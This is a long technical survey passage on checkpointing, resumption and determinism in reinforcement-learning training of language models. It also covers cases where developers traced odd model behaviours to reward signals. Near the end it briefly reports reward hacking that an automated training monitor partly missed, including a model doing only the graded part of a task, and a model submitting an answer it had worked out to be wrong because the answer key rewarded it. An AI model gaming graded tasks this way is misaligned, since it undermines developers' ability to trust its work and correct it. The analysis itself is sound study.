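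### Restarting part of a run

Zhang and colleagues describe systems that restart only the failed part of a run after a crash. In RobustRL, the machines that generate text can continue while the trainer recovers. In Laminar, if a generation machine fails, the trainer works with the remaining ones until a replacement is ready. WeChat-YATT tries to save an additional checkpoint when an online service is about to reclaim its GPUs, and can resume on a different number of GPUs.

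Restarting only part of a training system can make policy version numbers ambiguous. Suppose the trainer crashes after update 540 and returns to a checkpoint from update 500, while the generation machines still hold rollouts from version 540. The restored trainer would calculate the age of those rollouts as −40 updates, so a rule that rejects anything more than one update old would accept them. The trainer then computes updates 501 to 540 again from partly different data, which produces a second, different policy numbered 540.

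The stored log-probabilities still come from the policy that generated each response, so the trainer can calculate correct importance ratios. But anyone who later looks up version 540 could find the wrong weights. Adding a restart number to every policy version would remove the ambiguity. After a restart, the generation machines must also receive the restored weights before they generate anything new. AReaL and prime-rl both send them.

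### RLinf's promise of bit-for-bit resumption

RLinf's documentation makes the strongest claim of the seven. It says that saving the states of Adam and the random-number generators guarantees "bit-for-bit reproducibility after resume", and that saving the data loader's state prevents skipped or repeated samples.

RLinf's instructions for resuming say that it restores the data loader on every machine, but the documented checkpoint files only partly support this. The layout for Megatron includes a data loader file, while the layout for FSDP, PyTorch's method of dividing a model among GPUs, shows none. RLinf can also train with SAC, an algorithm that learns from a replay buffer of past experience. The documentation lists model, optimizer, scheduler and generator states in an SAC checkpoint, but no replay buffer. If the buffer is missing, the first update after a restart will use different data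 than it would have without the restart.

Even a checkpoint with every item in the table wouldn't guarantee identical results. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, by Hu, Huang and colleagues, who developed verl's deterministic mode, lists four reasons why two runs with the same configuration normally differ: variation in GPU arithmetic, the timing of requests, how the software assigns requests to machines, and which requests it processes together. These arise as the software runs, so no saved file can restore them. RLinf's page on resuming describes no settings that would control them.

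verl's solution shows how much work is involved. The trainer uses deterministic versions of GPU operations where they exist. The generation software, vLLM, has to give the same output for a request regardless of what else is in the batch. Each request gets a fixed priority and a predictable assignment to a machine, and the reward model scores one response at a time. This typically reduces throughput by 10% to 30% without a reward model and by much more with one. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend it only for debugging, testing and research. It doesn't work for agents that use tools over several turns, because the tools take a different amount of time in each run.

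The deterministic mode also removes the need to save the generation software's random-number state, because it seeds every request with a configured number plus the number of the replica (machine group) that handles it. Taken literally, this rule gives every request on a replica the same random numbers. Two requests for the same prompt on the same replica would then produce the same response, and a GRPO group of 16 responses spread over two replicas could contain only two different ones. Including the sample's number in the seed would avoid this and would still leave no random-number state to save.

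RLinf suggests confirming a resume by checking that the step number in the log continues from the right place. That check would pass even if the optimizer state, data position and random-number generators were all wrong. Hu and colleagues use a stricter test, in which they train a small model twice for five steps and compare the reward curves bit for bit. But both runs start from the beginning, so this tests determinism, not recovery. To test a resume, a developer could stop one run after step 3, resume it from a checkpoint, and compare its weights with those of the uninterrupted run after steps 4 and 5.

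RLinf's claim is therefore believable for the items it restores. The trainer can resume with exactly the weights, optimizer moments and random-number generator states it had before. The next update may still differ, depending on software settings that the checkpoint doesn't control.

### Failures that raise an error

Users' bug reports show that resume failures happen, and often how, but not how common they are, since people report only what they notice. The reports rarely measure the effect on the finished model. Some of those below come from supervised training or older reinforcement-learning software, which have to restore many of the same parts.

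The least dangerous failures stop the run before it trains on anything wrong. In *PPO - Load checkpoint from previous version fails*, a user of RLlib, a general reinforcement-learning library, saved a checkpoint with version 1.6 and tried to load it with version 1.10, but this failed because the checkpoint referred to code for the KL coefficient that the new version had removed. A developer replied that RLlib couldn't yet load checkpoints across versions and advised opening the file with version 1.6. Another RLlib user reported in July 2025 that a checkpoint from a machine with GPUs raised an error on a machine without them.

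Changing the planned length of a run can also cause an error. In *Trainer fails to resume training from a checkpoint*, a user had trained a speech model for 40,000 steps with Transformers and wanted to extend the run to 50,000. Resuming failed because the dataset, a stream of 28,024 samples, was too small, since 40,000 steps use at least 40,000 samples. The software probably tried to skip all the samples it had already used in a single pass through the stream and reached the end first.

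Some resume errors are deliberate. verl changed the layout of its Megatron checkpoints, and the current version rejects the old layout with a clear message. A script converts old checkpoints in place, by default without copying the data. TorchRL refuses formats it can't read but only warns when the versions of its supporting libraries have changed, so long runs can continue after an upgrade and the developer can decide whether the change matters.

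### Failures visible in a curve

Other failures let the run continue but change something that developers usually plot. In *Resuming from checkpoint with DQN and epsilon greedy*, an RLlib user describes stopping a run after a few iterations and resuming it. The step count returned to zero, and epsilon, the probability that the agent acts at random, returned to its starting value of 1. Epsilon normally falls as training proceeds. The agent was again acting entirely at random, and its performance collapsed as if training had started over. The user found no such problem with PPO and filed issue 28289.

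A reset KL coefficient is harder to notice. In *PPO cur_kl_coeff is not restored*, a user was training a PPO agent on a simulator that sometimes crashed, and the coefficient returned to its initial value from the configuration after every restore. A developer confirmed that RLlib should have restored it, and the user filed issue 22444. The coefficient was reset because the policy's saved state didn't include it. Change 22590 fixed this for the TensorFlow and PyTorch policies in February 2022, according to the file history of RLlib's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*.

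RLlib's controller multiplies the coefficient by 1.5 whenever the KL divergence is more than twice its target, so a restart after five increases in a row would have undone a 7.6-fold rise. The user could see the reset because RLlib reports the coefficient to TensorBoard, which plots training logs. The user also asked which unplotted values might be lost, but no one in the discussion answered.

The cause of a visible failure can remain unclear. *Loss spike when resuming from FSDP SHARDED_STATE_DICT checkpoint* describes a run on 16 machines using Hugging Face's Accelerate library. When the user resumed from a checkpoint divided among the GPUs, the loss jumped at once. It did not jump with a checkpoint that gathered the full state in one place, but saving that checkpoint took too long to be practical. The user suspected that the divided format had dropped or mismatched the optimizer state,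 or changed the precision of the weights.

The timing of the jump could help separate these explanations. Training software computes the loss on a batch before the optimizer uses that batch to change the weights. If the loss was already high on the first batch after the restart, a damaged optimizer can't have caused it, and the weights or the data must have been different. If the plotted value was an average over several steps, bad updates after the first batch could have raised it. Logging the first batch's loss separately or comparing the restored weights with the saved ones would settle the question.

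A software upgrade can damage a run even if the checkpoint is intact. In *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a user found that reinforcement learning went worse after they upgraded vLLM. A developer identified a possible cause in a change to how vLLM defined "processed" log-probabilities. A token's probability depends on whether the software computes it before or after applying sampling settings such as temperature. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 before temperature is applied have probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06 at a temperature of 0.5. If the trainer and the generation software use different definitions, the importance ratio for the second token is wrong by a factor of 3.4, although the policy hasn't changed. A checkpoint should therefore record the version of the generation software, and a buffer kept across an upgrade should record which definition its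 log-probabilities use.

NeMo RL plots a number that would reveal such a mismatch by comparing the probabilities that the training and generation software assign to the same tokens. NVIDIA says a steep rise past about 1% to 2% usually means a problem with how the weights are being updated. The plot should also reveal a restart that left old weights on the generation machines, but it wouldn't reveal a wrong β, reference policy or reward model, because both programs would still use the same policy weights.

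Convenience features can cause the largest resume failure, a return to step zero. If OpenRLHF finds no valid checkpoint in the directory, it starts training from scratch, so developers can use one script for the first launch and every restart. But if a storage problem has damaged the checkpoint, or the script points to an empty directory, the run starts over without raising an error. ChatLearn carries a similar risk because it resumes only if the user has set a path for saving the data position and a saved position exists there. Without that path, an automatic restart would load the original policy. Someone would have to check the step count or the reward curve to notice the mistake.

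### Failures without an obvious symptom

The best-documented silent failure is in verl, which had already adopted the Stateful DataLoader so that restarts would continue from the right batch. That worked during the first pass over the data, but in later epochs a restart restored the position within the epoch without restoring the order of the prompts. In November 2025, wlhgtc reported the problem and proposed a fix as change 4156.

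A verl maintainer reproduced the fault with ten items, numbered 0 to 9, in batches of four. The test saved its state after the first batch of the second epoch, items 4, 6, 9 and 3. The resumed run continued with 3, 8, 5 and 9, so it repeated items 3 and 9 and would miss items 0, 1, 2 and 7 in that epoch. An uninterrupted epoch would have missed only two items, because the loader drops the last incomplete batch. With a sampler that saves its own random state, the first batch was 1, 8, 2 and 7 and the resumed batch was 5, 0, 9 and 3, with no repeats.

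The first version of the fix ran the ordinary sampler through all the earlier epochs to reach the right place. An automated reviewer objected that this was slow and seemed to stop one epoch too early. wlhgtc disputed the second point but then adopted the resumable sampler that the maintainer had recommended. The project merged the change the day wlhgtc submitted it. A maintainer had asked wlhgtc to verify it on a real task, and wlhgtc reported after the merge that it worked. The box for adding an automated test was left unticked in the change's description. Without such a test, a later change to the data code could bring the fault back unnoticed.

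A user would have seen no sign of this failure, because the prompts were valid, the batches were the right size and the step count was correct. The reward might have shifted slightly because some prompts are easier than others, but it varies from batch to batch anyway.

lhoestq (2025) fixed a related fault in Hugging Face's data software in March 2025. When a run resumed partway through an epoch of streamed data, with worker processes that stayed alive between epochs, its epochs became shorter. The name of the fix refers to resuming with a new epoch, which suggests that the old starting position carried over into later passes. If so, a run that resumed 60% of the way through its data would have trained only on the last 40% in every epoch after that. A developer could have noticed this by counting the steps in each epoch.

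When a run restarts, Transformers by default skips through the data the run has already used, but users sometimes turn this off because it is too slow. In *Implementing Round Robin Batch Sampling with hf trainer*, a user who did so had a custom sampler that drew batches from several datasets in turn. The user then tried to restore the sampler's random-number generator directly and couldn't get it to work. Training can continue in that state, but with batches that the original run wouldn't have drawn at that point.

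Transformers also resumes if the file of random-number generator states is missing or a GPU's generator can't load its saved state. It logs a message and continues with whatever state the generators have. This is harmless under the equivalent standard unless a generator has returned to its original seed. A developer who needs an exact resume has to check the log or make the restart script stop when a file is missing.

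Public reports of lost rollout buffers are much harder to find than reports about data loaders or optimizers. This is only weak evidence that such losses are rare, because in most designs the buffer refills within a few steps and no error appears. Users also have no bug to report if their framework's documentation never said the buffer would be saved.

A framework can reveal some silent failures by reporting what it restored. After a partial load, TorchRL lists which components it loaded, which were missing, which were incompatible and which the user didn't request. This list would expose a missing optimizer or buffer immediately. It wouldn't have caught verl's fault, because the data loader loaded successfully, but without its sampler's random state.

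## Experiments on how far a resumed run departs from an uninterrupted one

Bug reports show that resumed runs lose state, but seldom how much this changes the finished model. Measuring the change requires interrupting a run on purpose and comparing it with a copy that never stopped.

### The ideal test

Suppose a developer trains a policy to step 500, saves everything that could affect step 501, and then continues several copies to step 1,000. One copy runs without stopping, and another resumes from the complete saved state. Each of the others resumes with one item missing, such as Adam's moments, the current β or the waiting rollouts, and uses whatever the software puts in its place.

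The resume from a complete checkpoint is the control. If it departs from the uninterrupted run, the restart itself is the cause, perhaps because requests now arrive in a different order. The effect of leaving out β is the difference between a resume without it and the control. The developer has to repeat these comparisons with several seeds, because two runs differ even when nothing is missing.

Experiments should test several save points, because an adaptive β may be near its initial value at one step and far from it at another. They should also restart the run repeatedly, since a job that the cluster stops every day loses the same unsaved item each time.

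Such a test needs nine arms, one for each of the seven omitted items and two for the complete runs. With five seeds per arm, that makes 45 continuations. At 500 steps of five minutes each, they would occupy a cluster for 78 days. With a small model and 20-second steps, they would take about five days.

Feng and colleagues carried out part of this design. They continued training ten times from one complete training state, with different random numbers each time, but didn't test leaving anything out of the restored state. Their results show how much resumed runs can differ even when the full state is restored. The effect of an omission would have to be distinguishable from that variation.

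### Ten faults in a hundred steps

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training*, compared two interrupted runs with an uninterrupted one. In each run, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100 steps. In the interrupted runs, they killed the trainer at a random moment in every ten-step interval. One of these runs restarted the whole job after each fault, and the other used their system, RobustRL, which restarts only the trainer and keeps the rollouts.

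In synchronous training, the three reward curves were similar but not identical. Chen and colleagues attribute the differences to GPU arithmetic, which they had not made deterministic. The curves differed more in a partly asynchronous mode, where the system no longer controlled the order of the prompts.

This covers the first half of the ideal test, and restarting ten times makes it more sensitive because any of the restarts could disturb the curve. But the paper doesn't measure how much repeated runs of the same method differ, so it's hard to judge what "similar" means. It also doesn't report whether the trainer restores the optimizer's moments or the random-number generator states along with the weights, so the matching trends can't show that those items were restored or that they were unnecessary.

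Chen and colleagues also argue for saving a checkpoint at every step. Otherwise, if the trainer returns to an older checkpoint, its weights no longer match those on the generation machines, and the run has to repeat both the updates and the slow generation. Developers rarely save this often in pretraining, where a step takes seconds, but a reinforcement-learning step can take minutes or hours. In their measurements, a save stopped the trainer for about 3 seconds while it copied data from the GPUs to memory. Writing the data to disk took about 10 more seconds, in the background.

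Suppose a step takes five minutes. Saving every step instead of every tenth adds nine saves, or 27 seconds, per ten steps. When the trainer fails, saving every step avoids losing an average of 4.5 completed steps, or about 22 minutes. Saving every step therefore saves time overall if the trainer fails more often than once every 500 steps, or about every 42 hours.

At the much higher failure rate in the experiment, restarts took up less than 5% of total time with RobustRL and about 20% when the whole job restarted. RobustRL helped most on software-engineering tasks with a 32-billion-parameter model, where episodes are long, and saved 3.5 to 4.5 hours per run there.

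### A sandbox out of step with the model

When the policy uses tools, a fault can change the training data as well as delay it. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Belayer*, injected faults with a probability of 0.5% into an existing training setup for agents. The faults reached 8.98% of episodes, because each episode has many steps at which something can fail. If the faults struck steps independently, that share corresponds to about 19 steps per episode:

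1 − 0.995¹⁹ ≈ 9%.

The validation curves changed visibly. In one example, the policy was debugging when an injected out-of-memory error appeared among its tool results. It treated the error as part of the task and searched for a memory problem, so it never found the real bug. Such an episode gets a low reward for reasons unrelated to the policy's skill.

Restarting a broken sandbox can cause a subtler error. After action k, the state of an episode consists of

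(model context, file system, running processes),

and Zhou and colleagues call it a consistent prefix if all three parts come from the same k. Suppose the policy correctly fixes a bug in action 6, the sandbox crashes, and the restart restores the files as they were after action 4. The context still contains the fix, but the files don't. The policy runs the tests, they fail, and it may abandon a correct solution. In a GRPO group where other attempts succeed, the tokens of the correct fix then get a negative advantage.

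Repeating the lost commands doesn't reliably restore the lost state. If a command added a line to a file before the crash, running it again adds a duplicate. Ordinary tools also capture only part of the state. Git restores committed code but not installed packages or untracked files, and a file-system snapshot omits a running server.

Belayer pauses every process after an action finishes, copies the changed files and the processes' memory, and marks the checkpoint as usable only when both copies are complete. After a crash, it builds a fresh container, restores the files and then the processes, and reloads the context from the same point. The policy then generates new actions from there. Keeping the completed part of the episode avoids most of the bias toward short episodes that comes from discarding unfinished ones.

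To test recovery, Zhou and colleagues ran fixed sequences of six actions and stopped the container at random times. Of 600 planned interruptions, 593 occurred while a sequence was running, and in each of those cases the final files and process state matched an undisturbed run. With no failures in 593 trials, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.5% for interruptions of this kind. The actions came from a script, so the test shows that the sandbox recovers correctly but not how the policy's training changes. Belayer can't undo changes outside the container, such as those to a remote database, and relies on the sandbox to block actions that would cause them.

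Belayer usually saves while the policy is writing its next response, when the sandbox is idle. It saves if

probability of failure × time needed to redo unsaved work ≥ expected delay from saving.

With a 1% chance of failure and 400 seconds of unsaved work, for example, a save is worthwhile if it is expected to delay the episode by at most 4 seconds. At a failure rate of 1% per step, generation took 48.7% longer when failed episodes restarted from the beginning, but only 1.5% longer with Belayer. The delay from saving depends heavily on storage. In a simulation, the adaptive rule added 2.1% to the running time on solid-state drives and 21.6% on hard disks, while saving after every action added 12.5% and 276.7%, respectively.

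Zhou and colleagues mostly measured time. They didn't compare a policy trained on correctly restored sandboxes with one trained on mismatched ones, so the damage a mismatch causes is still only inferred from cases like the memory error.

### Why the same seed can give different text

A complete checkpoint doesn't guarantee an exact resume. The least obvious reason is that the generation software's arithmetic depends on how many requests it is processing at once.

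Rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000 because rounding removes each 4, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds the same eight numbers in random orders and gets 102 different results.

According to the lab, the order of additions in text generation changes mainly because the batch size changes, not because a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order, as is commonly thought. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gives identical bits each time. With many requests, one core can calculate each sum from start to finish, but with few, the GPU splits each sum among several cores to keep them busy and then adds the partial results. The probabilities for one response can therefore depend on how many other responses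 the machine is generating.

After a restart, the resumed requests start together or arrive with different timing, which can slightly change the token probabilities. Suppose the restored random number generator produces 0.41537, and the software picks token A if the number is below A's probability. If that probability was 0.4154 before the restart and is 0.4153 after it, the same random number picks a different token, and the rest of the response changes with it.

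The remedy is *batch-invariant* kernels, small GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) tested them by sending prompts 50 times in randomly composed batches. Ordinary kernels produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt length, while batch-invariant kernels always produced exactly one.

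Making the training deterministic required more changes. LMSYS replaced PyTorch's usual function for picking tokens with one whose random noise depends only on the request and its seed. The slime project, which handled the training side, also fixed the order of arithmetic in the backward pass and in communication between GPUs. Two GRPO runs on an 8-billion-parameter model then gave identical curves.

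Slime's settings also make PyTorch raise an error if an operation has no deterministic version. The deterministic mode that Hu and colleagues built for verl only logs a warning and continues, so a developer who needs an exact resume has to check the log.

Moving a run to a different number of GPUs can also change how the software divides its sums. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) describes kernels that keep the same order of addition when the model is split among GPUs differently. This removes one obstacle to an exact resume on new hardware, but the guarantee covers only the calculation of probabilities, not gradients. IsoExec also computes a hash of every setting that can affect rounding, and the trainer and generator compare hashes before they run. A checkpoint could store that hash so a restarted job could detect a change in its arithmetic.

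### When the trainer and generator disagree

If a resumed run collapses, missing state may not be the cause. Differences between the probabilities that the trainer and the generator assign to the same tokens can cause a collapse even in a run that was never restarted.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of this mismatch with VeXact, a generation program that verl released in May 2026 and whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. One comparison used a 30-billion-parameter model and a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch. With vLLM, the standard generator, the model improved until about step 280, and then its validation reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, it kept improving and reached 0.534.

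The same study ran GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model in a way that nearly tests the effect of omitting stored log-probabilities. One version used the log-probabilities the generator had recorded for each token. Another ignored them and had the trainer recalculate them from the same old weights, as a restarted run might if its buffer had lost them.

| How the run got the old probabilities | Training reward |
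|---|---|
| trainer and generator matched (VeXact) | stayed around 0.93 |
| recorded by the generator | fell to about 0.4 |
| recalculated by the trainer | fell to about 0.4, partly recovered, then collapsed to near zero |

Recalculating the values gave the worst result, which supports saving the original ones. But the run also failed with the original values, and the experiment recalculated at every step, whereas a restart would recalculate only for the rollouts that were waiting. Training with VeXact also stayed stable with two other seeds. With ordinary software, limiting single tokens and rejecting whole responses together came close to VeXact's result.

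Recalculation also hid the problem. The measured KL divergence between the old and new policies stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps while the reward was already falling, so comparing a resumed run with the original by that curve alone would have missed the problem.

A mismatch in numerical precision can cause a similar failure. In *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL*, Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the easiest task they could devise, in which the best response is to stop immediately. When the trainer used 32-bit numbers and the generator used BF16, a 16-bit format, the model had learned almost nothing after 100 steps. It learned the task when both used the same format.

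The two programs' log-probabilities differed by 0.076 on average, or about 8% in probability, and by up to 3.05 on individual tokens, or a factor of 21. A token with a gap of 0.25 has a false importance ratio of 1.28, even though the policy hasn't changed. If its advantage is positive, a clipping limit of 1.2 removes it from the update. At step 3, the mismatched run clipped 13.5% of tokens and the matched run 1.0%. Turning clipping off restored learning even though the gap remained, which is strong evidence that clipping caused the failure.

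The task was deliberately simple, and the mismatched run also succeeded with a learning rate ten times as high. Still, resuming with a different precision setting could stop a run from learning even if every saved number is correct. The configuration that accompanies a checkpoint should therefore include the precision of both programs.

Results on larger tasks are mixed. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached a higher reward within 100 steps when the two programs matched exactly. Jiang found no meaningful gain over 50 steps with a 35-billion-parameter model, but a test that short would also have missed the decline at step 280 in the VeXact study. Jiang also cites a run at Fireworks in which clipping discarded about 45% of tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20. The delay before a mismatch does visible damage evidently varies a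 lot, so a few steps of normal training after a restart are weak evidence that the restart introduced no mismatch.

### What determinism costs

The projects report their slowdowns in different ways. The table converts them to running time relative to the ordinary software.

| Project | What becomes identical | Part timed | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | output for any batch size | generation | 1.6 |
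| LMSYS | output for any batch size | generation | 1.3 |
| vLLM | trainer's and generator's probabilities | whole run | 2.4 |
| Jiang | trainer's and generator's probabilities | whole step | 1.25 |
| Hu and colleagues | two complete runs, without a reward model | whole run | 1.1 to 1.4 |

The models and hardware differ, so the table is not a ranking of the methods, but the slowdown from matching the two programs has clearly shrunk. vLLM's figure comes from an early version that lacked some of the usual optimizations. IsoExec kept most of them and lengthened the average step from 1,225 to 1,534 seconds.

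A 25% slowdown is small for an omission test, though it would be substantial for a run that lasts weeks. When training is fully deterministic, a run resumed from a complete checkpoint should match the uninterrupted one exactly, so if one item is left out, the first difference must come from that item. One pair of runs is therefore enough to show that an item matters to the next update. Finding out whether the omission makes the finished model better or worse still takes several seeds, because even a difference in the last digit can grow. This test isn't yet possible in verl for multi-turn agents.

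### How large an effect a test could detect

Several recent studies repeated the same training with different seeds and found that average scores varied little between runs. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), GRPO's average score over six mathematics benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.46 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.44 for a 7-billion-parameter one. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports a similar spread on coding problems, at most 0.5 points with 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 with 7 billion.

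*WinDOM* (2026) is closer to a resume, because its three GRPO runs began from byte-identical weights. The seed controlled which 8,000 prompts each run used, their order and the sampling of responses. Final accuracy on three tests of operating a computer screen differed by 0.4 to 0.9 points between the best and worst runs. A single restart that lost the prompt position and random-number generator states would probably change the final score by no more than this, since the prompts and random states in these runs differed from the first step.

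Scores on a single benchmark vary more between runs than averages over several benchmarks do. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged between 49.5 and 50.2 over six benchmarks, but their scores on one of them, the AIME 2024 competition, ranged from 24.2 to 26.5. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) gave a model 256 attempts at each AIME problem and counted the problems it solved at least once. The models from three GRPO runs solved 43.3%, 44.4% and 47.8% of the problems.

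These spreads determine how small a difference an omission test can detect. A standard t-test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 3.1 standard deviations with three runs per arm, or about 1.3 with ten. The table applies this to four measures. The standard deviations for the middle two were calculated from the three published scores.

| Measure | Standard deviation | Detectable with 3 runs per arm | Detectable with 10 runs per arm |
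|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six mathematics benchmarks, 7B model (*The Illusion of Diversity*) | 0.44 | 1.4 points | 0.6 points |
| AIME 2024 accuracy (*Bringing Value Models Back*) | 1.2 | 3.7 points | 1.6 points |
| AIME problems solved in 256 attempts (*When Correct Solutions Repeat*) | 2.4 | 7 points | 3 points |
| Share of failures the model admits (Feng and colleagues, median) | 10 | 31 points | 13 points |

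A test with three seeds could therefore rule out a large loss of mathematical ability while missing a 20-point change in how often the model admits failure. Someone investigating a restart may want to know about behavior that the reward doesn't cover, and detecting changes in it can take many more runs.

Standard deviations can also mislead when an occasional run fails. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seed. Two scored about 76 and the third scored 68.7. If the third had been the only run resumed without its optimizer state, the missing state would have looked like the cause.

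Using the same seeds in every arm can reduce the noise in comparisons between arms. *The Illusion of Diversity* compared GRPO with another method on three shared seeds. For the smaller model, the two methods' standard deviations were 0.46 and 0.60, so the difference between independent runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.76. The three paired differences were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of only 0.17. Pairing doesn't always help this much. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, it greatly reduced the noise in the 256-attempt score but not in single-attempt accuracy.

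Studying the first few steps after a restart takes less compute than studying the final model. For example, a single run could confirm the prediction that a restart makes an oversized first update if it loses Adam's moments but keeps the step counter. A developer could log the size of the update, the share of clipped tokens and the KL penalty for 20 steps in each arm, then run the long comparison only for omissions that caused a clear change.

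### Items that no one appears to have tested

No published experiment on language models appears to have resumed an interrupted run with only one of the following missing: the adaptive KL coefficient, the prompt position, the waiting rollouts, the version of the reward source, the optimizer's moments, the critic or the current reference policy.

NVIDIA reset the optimizer, Beechey and colleagues used random critics, and Skywork used an outdated reference policy. These are the nearest evidence for what happens when those items are missing, but none of them isolates the loss of one item in a restart. The evidence is most direct for the state of the random-number generators, because Feng and colleagues continued runs with fresh random numbers. Their runs therefore don't show what happens if a restart repeats old ones.

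In 2022, Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues trained smaller agents on video games and simulated control tasks, periodically resetting part or all of each agent's networks but keeping its replay buffer. The agents recovered quickly and often ended up performing better than agents whose networks were never reset. They could relearn from the buffer because it held a large share of the experience they had collected.

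A language model's buffer usually holds far less data. Yoo and colleagues' buffer covers at most ten steps of rollouts, which is far too little to rebuild a policy trained for thousands of steps. Testing how a run changes when it resumes without its stored data would be most informative for data that accumulates slowly, such as rare correct answers to hard prompts.

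## Cases where a developer traced a behaviour to a reward signal

Nobody appears to have run the omission tests, but developers have sometimes noticed an odd behavior in a model and traced it to the reward that caused it. These investigations relied on stored rollouts, scores from individual rewards or weights saved during training, so they give some idea of which records are worth keeping.

Most of the accounts come from the developers, who chose which ones to publish. A published case can show that a particular record made a particular discovery possible, but not how often such inquiries fail, because a company has little reason to publish one that found nothing.

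### OpenAI's goblins

The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find the increase especially alarming until a few months later, when the words appeared even more often in GPT-5.4's responses.

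The first lead came from records of how people used ChatGPT. Users could choose a personality for the model, and the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. This alone didn't show that a reward was the cause, because the instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, and people who chose it may also have asked more about fantasy games.

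OpenAI next turned to the outputs that its models had generated during reinforcement learning. With the help of Codex, its coding agent, it compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. For each reward signal, this gives

uplift = average score with a creature word − average score without one.

One signal stood out, the one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. Its uplift was positive in 76.2% of the datasets.

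Comparing outputs for the same task removes differences in difficulty, but it doesn't show why the outputs with goblins scored higher. Playful responses may mention goblins more often and score highly because they are playful. A developer could test this by replacing each mention of a goblin in the stored outputs with an ordinary word and rescoring them with the same version of the reward model. OpenAI reports no such test. Training on this signal would make goblins more common whether it rewards the goblins themselves or the playfulness.

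OpenAI also doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number that fits 76.2% is 21, with a positive uplift in 16 of them. A signal with no preference would show a positive uplift in at least 16 of 21 datasets about 1.3% of the time, so if OpenAI compared several dozen signals, one could have done so by chance. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because this signal belonged to the personality already identified in the usage data.

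The uplift could have been small. Under the formula for the optimal policy with β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds of a response by 2.7, about the size of the rise after GPT-5.1. For a rare word, an advantage that small would not show up in a plot of average reward.

The reward explained why the model mentioned goblins in Nerdy responses, but the model also mentioned them without the Nerdy instructions, and OpenAI had applied the reward only when those instructions were present. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training with and without the instructions, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. If the rate went from 1% to 3% with the instructions, for example, it might have gone from 0.01% to 0.03% without them. The instructions presumably stayed the same during training, so they can't explain the rise, and OpenAI concluded that the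 habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's other responses. Another reward that favored creatures in all responses could have produced the same pattern, though there is no sign of one in the comparison of reward signals.

For this work, OpenAI needed each rollout's text, instructions and training step, and either the score from each reward signal or a way to recompute it. With only the total reward for each rollout, it could have found that creature words went with higher rewards, but not which signal was responsible. If it had deleted the text, it could have generated new responses from saved checkpoints and rescored them, as long as it still had the old reward models.

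It also helped that OpenAI could search for the behavior by name. Finding a subtler habit in stored rollouts requires a person or a model to recognize it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a test of the company's automated monitor for training episodes. The monitor detected about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough to raise a serious alert. It didn't reliably detect some cases in which the model did only the graded part of a task.

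### How a reward outlasts its run

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed the mentions as soon as they tried the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them.

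Part of the explanation is that developers often use responses a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised training, sometimes of a later model. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the supervised data for GPT-5.5. Its account doesn't separate the effect of these examples from that of any rewards GPT-5.5 received before the fix.

A log of only the run that produced a model would not show this route. Tracing it requires a link from each supervised example to its source rollout and the reward that rollout received. These links would also make the cleanup more thorough. A filter for "goblin" catches only the words someone has thought to include, and OpenAI had to investigate further to find that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. With the links, a developer could find every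 example that the Nerdy signal had scored highly, whatever animal it mentioned.

### A wrong answer key

In a smaller case, Anthropic connected a behavior to the reward for a single problem. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes training episodes in which the model went back and forth between two answers, often in apparent distress. In one episode, the model repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 but wrote 48, and it eventually blamed a demon and submitted 48.

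The correct answer was 24, but the answer key used for training listed 48, so the model had earned more reward for the wrong number. Anthropic often found this behavior on problems with faulty keys. It also traced the model's internal computation and found that a component promoting "48" became active while the model was still processing the question, which indicates that the model had memorized the answer.

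The weights could show that the model had memorized 48, but not why, since its training text might have contained a faulty solution. Only the version of the answer key used in the run tied the number to a reward. If someone had corrected the key without keeping a copy, the records would have suggested that the model kept giving an answer that had never been rewarded. Anthropic didn't see this behavior in ordinary trial use, so the practical harm was probably small.

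### Reasoning that reached the reward code

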